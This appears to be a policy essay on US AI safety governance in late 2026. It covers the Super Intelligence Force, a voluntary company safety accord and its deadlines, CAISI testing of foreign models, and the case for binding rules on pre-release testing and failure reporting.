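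The number of developers who stay outside varies by arrangement. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed the White House's safety accord of September 2026. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have no testing agreement with CAISI, but CAISI has tested their models. It can tell the public or American companies what it finds, but it cannot make a Chinese developer change a model or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

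Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, cites foreign competition as a reason not to slow AI development. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he says there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop rivals from advancing. This is a fair argument against a general pause, but a weak one against a narrow filter. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons hardly delays model development, so an American company loses little by using one even if its rivals do not.

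### Voluntary promises and binding rules

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The voluntary accord commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. They met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. The table also includes the date by which the Super Intelligence Force must report.

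| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal safety team, hires an outside auditor and announces a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls are in place; an independent committee of each board aims to have met to review compliance |
| 12 February 2027 | The Force's 120 days, counted from its first meeting on 15 October, run out |

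The dates make a broken promise easier to notice, but the consequences of breaking one are unclear. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The promises also overlap only slightly with the work on dangerous content. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House statement more fully than Reuters does. The technical controls will cover areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity", but their stated purpose is to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so a company could meet every deadline and still let its model answer a user's question about nerve agents.

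The Force's report may matter more. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it must cover AI risks, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The reported charter also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The Force has asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on risk, which will include biosecurity and dual-use applications.

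Requiring companies to report every attempted bypass would be a mistake, because ordinary users try to get around safeguards all the time. Limiting the duty to methods that work on many different requests would produce far fewer but more useful reports. Companies could also describe these methods without handing over anyone's conversation, which would avoid much of the difficulty under the Stored Communications Act.

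Voluntary arrangements are best suited to sharing expertise, which is hard to compel by law, and to revising lists of dangerous content, because legislatures are slow. They are weakest when a company has a strong reason to leave. If a developer learns before a profitable release that its model gives real help with a pathogen, a voluntary agreement lets it stop the tests or release the model anyway. A binding rule would apply to both the developer and its competitors, so being cautious would put each of them at less of a disadvantage.

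Officials can apply even a binding rule arbitrarily. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under an existing statute, which the appeals court read as leaving the defence secretary wide discretion. The Commerce Department used its export powers without publishing its concerns. A law would therefore protect developers from political pressure only if it also restricted officials, for example by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. The current arrangements, though called voluntary, have few such limits.

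The most sensible division would leave content standards to voluntary technical work and have the law require independent tests of the most capable models before release, reports of serious failures, and published rules for choosing trusted partners. These requirements would not apply to a foreign developer with no business in the United States, but they would make cooperation depend less on whether a company is on good terms with the administration.

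Only Congress can make such duties last beyond one administration. Representative Lori Trahan criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Kupor has said the government will not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, and he points to existing product liability laws. Those laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, which is too late when the harm comes from a weapon. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.
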